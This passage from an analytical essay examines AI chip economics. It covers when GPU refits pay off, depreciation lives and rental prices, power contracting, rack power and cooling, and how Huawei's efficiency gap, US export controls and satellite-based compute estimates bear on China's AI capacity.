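These are the earliest ages at which a refit covers its cost, but the best ages are later. Waiting another year would get the owner a better chip, and an owner who refits every 18 months would not have finished paying for the last set. The comparison between rows is more useful than the ages themselves. At a constant value of computing, chips stay worth keeping 2.4 times as long with 15% growth as with 40%.

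Rents can fall faster than 10% a year. According to Zeoli, the A100's rent has fallen 18% a year since 2020. At that rate, a refit would still pay after 1.8 years with 40% growth, but with 15% growth it would never pay unless new chips also became cheaper.

Published advice on when to replace hardware depends on the same growth rate. *CEO-DC* (2025) describes a study that recommends replacing CPUs every four years but GPUs every two, because GPUs' efficiency at inference doubles every three years. Varying the interval may work better than a fixed schedule. A case study in *An opportunity to improve Data Center Efficiency* (2025) found that upgrade cycles of varying length, planned around future servers, balanced cost and performance better. NVIDIA's uneven progress is another reason to vary the interval. For example, a company doing 8-bit work gained no performance per watt by moving from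 the GB200 to the B300, and would have done better to wait for Rubin.

### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Company accounts assume longer lives than most of the table suggests. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it, so a longer life means a smaller expense each year and a higher reported profit. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected these server lives from the latest annual reports:

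| Company | Server life | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment | Some cut from 6 to 5 in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | – |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | – |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 in 2023 |

Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for its servers on the same day that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, especially in AI, according to filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The change raised Amazon's depreciation by $1.4 billion in 2025, while Meta's lowered its depreciation by $2.9 billion.

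The investor Michael Burry argues that large technology companies overestimate the useful lives of their equipment and will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from Brightman, who puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, disagrees. Under accounting rules, depreciation depends on how long a particular company expects to use a machine, so two companies can assign different lives to the same chip. A company that overestimates this period also has to correct it later, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early.

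The chips last well beyond three years. Zeoli cites a research cluster where operators physically replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s each year. Google Cloud kept its P100s running until nine years after their launch.

H100 rental prices fell from more than $8 an hour in mid-2023 to a low of $1.70 for one-year contracts in October 2025. By Zeoli's estimate, a $40,000 H100 bought in the second half of 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in under two years. At $1.70 an hour, the same purchase would earn about $8,000 a year and take five years to pay back. Even if a six-year life is realistic for both chips, the one rented at $1.70 would be a poor investment.

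Rents have since recovered. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly H100 rent of $2.74 for transactions in mid-October and $3.53 for advertised rates. Older chips are in demand too. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by the data company Ornn, reports that occupancy of rented A100s rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, while their rents rose 20%. Ornn calculates that, on one open mixture-of-experts model, a fully used A100 produces text at less than half the cost of producing it on an H100. CoreWeave has signed an A100 contract that runs to 2029. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, says customers are already competing for the more than 130,000 GPUs that come off contract in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026).

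This is good evidence that old chips are useful during a shortage, but weaker evidence of what they will earn afterwards. Rubin's $3.57 an hour, divided among the 8.8 H100s it replaces at 8 bits, is about $0.40 per H100, which is no more than an H100 costs to run. If buyers could get all the Rubin GPUs and power they wanted, H100 rents for 8-bit work could fall a long way. At 16 bits the figure is $0.88, so the slowdown at that precision protects the value of older chips. Rajgopal (2026) similarly argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the continued use of an old chip doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment paid off.

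Power constraints can keep old GPUs profitable, as Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports, even when the refit calculation favours replacing them. A general shortage of power limits how much new computing anyone can switch on, which raises rents for every chip already running. An individual owner would still gain by replacing its chips, but only if it can buy new ones and its building can power and cool them. Contracts can also make replacement harder. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) notes that owners rarely move a rack once it is installed, and that loan terms forbid CoreWeave and two similar companies from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

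I think six years is a reasonable guess for how long a chip will run, but it is risky to assume the chip will earn good money for that long. A builder whose plan fails if strong income lasts only three years is betting that the shortage will continue.

### How much power to contract

Suppose a company wants 10²² FLOP/s of 8-bit computing in 2031. With Rubin at maximum power, that would take about 2,000 MW today. This is how much it would take in five years:

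| Efficiency growth a year | Power needed in 2031 |
|---|---|
| 15% | 990 MW |
| 25% | 660 MW |
| 34% | 460 MW |
| 40% | 370 MW |

If the company contracts for 370 MW and efficiency grows by only 15% a year, it will have 37% of the computing it planned. It can't make up the shortfall quickly. Newkirk and colleagues report that waits for a grid connection exceed five years in some US regions, and that gas turbine makers quote four to seven years. If the company contracts for 990 MW and efficiency grows by 40% a year, it will have 620 MW to spare, which it can use for more chips, lease out or give up.

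The two mistakes also differ in cost. At current rents, the refitted site earns about $28 million a year per megawatt after all costs. Allow for a steep fall in rents and assume a tenth of that, $2.8 million. Utilities charge large customers for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, and at an assumed $15 per kW per month, an idle megawatt costs $0.18 million a year. The company should keep adding power until the chance of needing the next megawatt drops to

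0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 2.8) ≈ 6%

If the company also constructs a building for each megawatt, at an assumed $1.2 million a year, an idle megawatt costs $1.38 million and the threshold rises to 33%. So it makes sense to reserve power generously, build more cautiously and buy chips last.

Meta is following a similar order for 2028 and beyond. In July, Meta (2026) told investors that it is laying data-centre and network foundations now and will choose the servers later. It also said that others were offering to buy its computing capacity for well above what it had paid. For the nearer term, it is renting capacity. Multi-year cloud deals and infrastructure purchases added $107 billion to its commitments in the first quarter, according to Meta's April remarks.

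When data-centre builders reserve more power than they need, utilities may build lines and substations for demand that never arrives, and other customers can end up paying for them. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report in which Virginia's legislature estimated that data-centre growth could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

Some operators generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Newkirk and colleagues modelled solar panels with batteries, gas turbines and grid connections across the continental US. Solar with batteries was rarely the cheapest source of energy, but earlier work estimated that it takes about two years to permit and build. Once they counted the computing lost while waiting, solar with direct-current wiring was the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas turbines arrived sooner.

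Their results imply an average cost of roughly $0.41 per kWh for that design, about six times the $0.07 assumed above. For a 100 MW site, the difference adds about $300 million a year. Opening one year earlier would bring in $2.77 billion at current rents, enough to cover the extra cost for nine years. The case for opening early weakens if rents fall, and it depends on having chips ready to install when the power arrives.

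### Why efficient chips still need more power per rack

An H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, so a rack of four needs about 41 kW. 2CRSi gives these figures for NVIDIA's later racks:

| Rack | Year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 135–140 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 190–230 kW |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | 600 kW |

Better performance per watt has not reduced these numbers because

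rack power = rack throughput ÷ performance per watt

From the GB300 rack to the Rubin rack, 8-bit throughput rose 3.5-fold and performance per watt about 2.1-fold, so rack power rose about 1.65-fold. NVIDIA packs GPUs tightly because the fast copper links between them work only over short distances, and it uses efficiency gains to fit more computing into each rack.

Power per rack would grow faster if efficiency gains slowed. If NVIDIA raised rack throughput 3.5-fold again over two years, power per rack would grow 1.8-fold with efficiency rising 40% a year and 2.6-fold with efficiency rising 15%. A builder who expects a slowdown should therefore plan for more power per rack, unless NVIDIA settles for smaller increases in throughput.

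Each rack draws more power, so a site with the same total power needs fewer of them. The 76,000 H100s fill almost 2,400 racks, while 100 MW of Rubin fits in 400. At 600 kW per rack, 100 MW would fill about 150. Floor space becomes less of a constraint than the pipes and cables that reach each rack.

### Liquid cooling and 800 volts

Cooling a 227 kW rack takes about 3.6 litres of water a second, or about 12.5 cubic metres of air a second, if the coolant warms by 15 °C on its way through. The GB300 rack still uses air for about 10% of its cooling, but the Rubin rack uses none.

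Electrical current causes a similar problem. Current equals power divided by voltage, and today's racks distribute power internally at about 48 V:

227 kW ÷ 48 V ≈ 4,700 A

600 kW ÷ 48 V = 12,500 A

600 kW ÷ 800 V = 750 A

The copper bar that feeds a Rubin rack is rated for up to 5,000 A, so 48 V is near its limit. Heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so moving from 48 V to 800 V cuts that loss by a factor of about 280 for the same power and the same conductor. Builders can therefore use thinner copper.

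Rubin racks ship with 48 V distribution, and customers preparing for Rubin Ultra can add 800 V direct current. NVIDIA demonstrated the 800 V system at its engineering laboratory in July (Roach, 2026, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*). The higher-voltage system would suit solar sites with batteries, which already produce direct current.

2CRSi says that unprepared buildings delay Rubin installations more often than a lack of chips does. It sells liquid-cooled servers, so it has an interest in saying so, but the refit calculation shows how expensive such a delay can be. It suggests an eight-GPU Rubin server that draws about 24 kW for older halls. Owners can add these servers a few at a time, though they still need liquid cooling.

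A data-centre hall has to outlast several generations of chips. According to *The limits to Meta's AI ambitions* (Nusca, 2026), Microsoft plans to extend the accounting life of its data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25. Over 25 years, a hall would hold at least four sets of servers if each set lasted six years. Nobody knows what the last set will need, so it is worth paying early for wide pipes, strong floors and room for new power equipment, because these are expensive to add around running machines. The racks' cooling plates and power supplies can wait until the owner has chosen the chips.

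## What do efficiency gaps mean for countries without the newest nodes?

Huawei's current AI chips need about four times as much electricity as NVIDIA's newest racks to do the same 16-bit arithmetic, and about nine times as much for 8-bit arithmetic. China could probably supply that power for the few chips Huawei can make. Until at least 2028, its shortage of chips and memory will limit its AI compute far more than the efficiency gap will.

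### Huawei's cabinets and NVIDIA's racks

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. US export controls bar it from TSMC's advanced nodes, so it depends increasingly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the compute dies of the current Ascend 950 on its N+3 process, which fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which NVIDIA uses for Rubin, fits 224 million.

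Huawei gives the power of a whole Atlas 950 cabinet, with 64 Ascend chips and 16 CPUs, as about 100 kW. The fairest comparison is therefore with a whole NVIDIA rack or server. This table gives peak TFLOP/s per watt, using 140 kW for the GB300 rack and 227 kW for Rubin:

| System | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 cabinet (2026) | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Server with eight H100s (2022) | 0.78 | 1.55 | – |
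| GB300 rack (2025) | 1.29 | 2.57 | 7.71 |
| Vera Rubin rack (2026) | 1.27 | 5.55 | 11.10 |

Dividing NVIDIA's figures by Huawei's gives the power that Atlas cabinets would need to match 100 MW of NVIDIA equipment:

| To match 100 MW of | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 250 MW | 260 MW | – |
| GB300 racks | 410 MW | 440 MW | 680 MW |
| Vera Rubin racks | 410 MW | 940 MW | 970 MW |

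Two details make Huawei's efficiency look slightly better than it is. Lockwood notes in *Ascend 910* that Huawei's ratings for this silicon include the general-purpose vector units as well as the matrix units, while NVIDIA's include only the Tensor Cores. The published rates imply that the vector units supply about 11% of the 16-bit figure and 6% of the 8-bit one. The 100 kW figure also excludes the communications cabinets, and a full Atlas system has one of these for every four compute cabinets.

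However, 100 kW may be what the cabinet can supply rather than what it draws. It works out to 1,560 W per chip, but Huawei rates a plug-in card with a slightly cut-down version of the chip at under 600 W. When power is measured per card instead of per cabinet, Rubin's advantage falls to at most 5.7 times at 8 bits and 2.5 times at 16 bits. The card has slower memory and no optical links between cabinets, so the gap for a large system probably lies between the card and cabinet figures.

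The gap is also much smaller in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model generates answers. Per kilowatt, a GB300 rack has 1.6 times the memory bandwidth of an Atlas cabinet. A Rubin rack has 2.7 times at the 22 TB/s per GPU that NVIDIA first announced, or 2.4 times at the 19.2 TB/s now on its product page. Software, however, widens the gap. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than NVIDIA's, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. If poor software cuts utilisation by a third, every figure in the second table rises by half.

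### Will followers catch up?

The arithmetic partly supports the argument that trailing foundries gain when TSMC slows down. When TSMC's nodes improved efficiency by 20% a year, a foundry five years behind made chips that used 2.5 times as much power for the same work. At today's 14% a year, a foundry five years behind makes chips that use 1.9 times as much.

But that helps a trailing chipmaker only if its own processes keep improving. Export controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and Epoch AI expects them to hold SMIC at a 5 nm-class process or worse until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by only about 20%. If SMIC's efficiency did not improve for four years while TSMC's grew 14% a year, the manufacturing gap would widen by a factor of 1.7.

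Manufacturing also accounts for the smaller part of the gap. SMIC doesn't publish power figures that can be compared with TSMC's. If N+3 were only as efficient as TSMC's N7, moving to a 3 nm node would allow 2.2 times as much work per joule. Other factors would account for the rest of Rubin's 8-bit advantage, which is more than fourfold. So even unrestricted access to TSMC's best node would not close Huawei's efficiency gap.

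The 8-bit figures fit well with the opposite argument, that the gap keeps growing because design, memory and packaging also advance. NVIDIA's performance-per-watt lead over the same Atlas cabinet grows from 2.6 times with the H100 to 4.4 with the GB300 and 9.4 with Rubin. At 16 bits, however, the lead grows from 2.5 times with the H100 to 4.1 with the GB300 and stays there with Rubin, because NVIDIA chose not to widen its 16-bit units. Rubin therefore puts a Chinese laboratory that trains in 16 bits no further behind per watt than the GB300 did.

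NVIDIA's lead over Huawei is larger per chip than per watt. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's best chip to have roughly 17.5 times the throughput of Huawei's by 2027, compared with about 7 times for the B300 today. Much of that lead comes from larger packages that draw more power. At 4 bits, for example, Rubin is 22 times as fast as Huawei's plug-in card but has nearly four times the power rating.

Huawei's roadmap also relies on larger packages. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that the company sped up its plans in September, and Lockwood puts the first Ascend 960 in early 2027. The 960 should be twice as fast as the 950, but SMIC will make it on the same N+3 process. Adding more silicon from the same process increases both speed and power use, so without better circuits the 960 would do little more work per watt.

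Huawei's longer-term plan, called LogicFolding, is to stack layers of logic, starting with an Ascend chip in 2030. Stacking shortens some wires, which saves energy, but each transistor still uses the same energy per switch, and the heat has to escape through a smaller area. LogicFolding therefore does more to compensate for SMIC's low transistor density than for its energy inefficiency. NVIDIA plans to stack logic two years earlier, on A16.

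The second argument is stronger for this decade at 8 and 4 bits, but neither argument describes 16-bit arithmetic well. The first could still prove right over a longer period, because ordinary CMOS may have only about a tenfold efficiency gain left and the leader will reach that limit first.

### Can plentiful electricity replace efficient chips?

Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* China has, argue that its electricity boom could help it narrow the AI gap. One planned site shows how the substitution would work. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre with at least that many Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 with faster memory. In Atlas cabinets, they compare with Rubin like this:

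| For 147 EFLOP/s at 8 bits | Ascend 950DT | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 160,000 | 8,400 |
| Cabinets or racks | 2,500 | 117 |
| Equipment power | 250 MW | 27 MW |

A buyer who can get the chips can afford the power to run them. The extra 223 MW would cost about $137 million a year at $70 per MWh, while the chips alone would cost $3.2 billion, or $640 million a year over five years, at Epoch AI's assumed price of around $20,000 per 950DT.

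Getting the chips is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek's site would take half of them. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips widely abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

China has ample power to run all the AI chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of what NVIDIA will ship. At about 1.5 kW each, including servers, they would draw 2.3 GW. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 GW of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 GW in the US. Doubling the efficiency of every Ascend chip would free only about 1 GW, and Huawei would have no extra chips to use that power.

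High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Before US controls tightened in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from domestic makers in 2028 would raise its output to only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

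Memory will limit China less as Chinese memory makers expand. NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. At the Atlas cabinet's efficiency, those chips would need 40 to 61 GW, at least about twice China's present data-centre capacity. If Huawei doubled that efficiency by then, they would still need 20 to 30 GW. Electricity could therefore start to matter around 2030 if Huawei gets enough memory to make that many chips.

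China's grid also has limits. Experts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) want data centres to move non-urgent work to hours when renewable power is plentiful, because computing is putting growing pressure on the grid.

### The 23.6-fold and 3.54-fold gaps

Imports could relieve the chip shortage faster than SMIC can. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT FutureTech estimated that the US export rules of January 2025 hold other countries' chips behind by a factor of 23.6. They estimated that the gap shrinks to a factor of 3.54 if NVIDIA can sell its H200 abroad, which the US agreed in December 2025 to allow for approved customers.

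Both figures are ratios of single-chip performance, not efficiency. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is dense throughput in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits, at whichever precision gives the highest result. The H200 does 1,979 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 15,800. The B300, the fastest chip in the study, has a TPP of about 56,000, which is 3.54 times as high. The 23.6 figure is the ratio of the B300's TPP to that of the H20, a slower chip NVIDIA designed for export.

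A B300 draws up to 1,400 W, twice the H200's 700 W, so its 3.54-fold advantage per chip is 1.77-fold per watt. The per-chip figure is out of date, because Rubin's TPP of 140,000 is 8.8 times the H200's. Rubin's 8-bit performance per watt is 2.7 times the H200's.

An H200 would still be a large improvement on an Ascend chip. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If H200 servers draw as much power as H100 servers, those chips would need 3.8 GW. Atlas cabinets with the same 8-bit throughput would need about 10 GW.

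The rules changed again after the estimate, when a Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule formally removes most of the January 2025 framework but restores licence requirements for countries including China. Exporting an H200 to China therefore still requires a licence, and the actual gap depends on how many licences the government grants. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers.

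Its other main target is remote access, which earlier controls left open. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, whose servers draw roughly 1 MW, or 86 Rubin GPUs, whose racks draw only 0.27 MW, so an inspector could not enforce the threshold from power readings alone.

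Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gaps last. They point to Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to stop rivals in America and Europe from building their own industries. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's forecast for 2030, because an export control can fail in the long run and still delay the target country by a decade.

### Estimating compute from a site's power

Outsiders often estimate a country's AI compute from its data centres' power, because satellites can photograph buildings and cooling equipment but not the chips inside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and concluded that four buildings could hold 286 MW of computing equipment.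 Blurred fan blades in one image helped show which buildings were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also allows for empty racks, since operators fill only about 76% of those in the area. It puts the three working buildings at 170 MW. The next table shows how much 8-bit compute that power would support with different equipment:

| Equipment drawing 170 MW | 8-bit compute | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
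| Ascend 950 cabinets | 100 EFLOP/s | 51,000 |
| Ascend 910C and 910B, Epoch AI's estimate | 160 EOP/s | 81,000 |
| H100 servers | 264 EFLOP/s | 133,000 |
| GB300 racks | 437 EFLOP/s | 221,000 |
| Vera Rubin racks | 944 EFLOP/s | 477,000 |

The same cooling towers could serve a campus with the computing power of 51,000 H100s or 477,000, depending on which chips it houses. An analyst who assumed GB300 racks would overestimate the campus's computing power by a factor of 2.7. Cottier and Bye narrowed the range by using Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened, but their 90% interval still runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents.

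A newer chip can also be less efficient than an older one. The 910C appears to do about 1.6 times as much 8-bit work per watt as the newer 950. The power estimate is rough, and the 910C's 8-bit rate is for integers, but a real decline is plausible. A teardown found TSMC dies in the 910C, while Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the 950 and has shrunk each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to reduce losses from defects. Epoch AI's projection for the campus follows the same pattern. A building due in 2028, which Epoch AI expects to hold 950DTs, adds 135 MW but the equivalent of only 37,000 H100s.

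With grid records, an analyst could use actual consumption instead of estimating cooling capacity, but would still have to identify the chips. National totals are even less certain. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

If efficiency gains slow, a site's power will become a better guide to its compute, because old and new chips will do similar amounts of work per watt. NVIDIA's last two racks already differ by about 1% in work per watt at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision they differ by a factor of 2.2, so an analyst also has to know which precision the site's owner uses.
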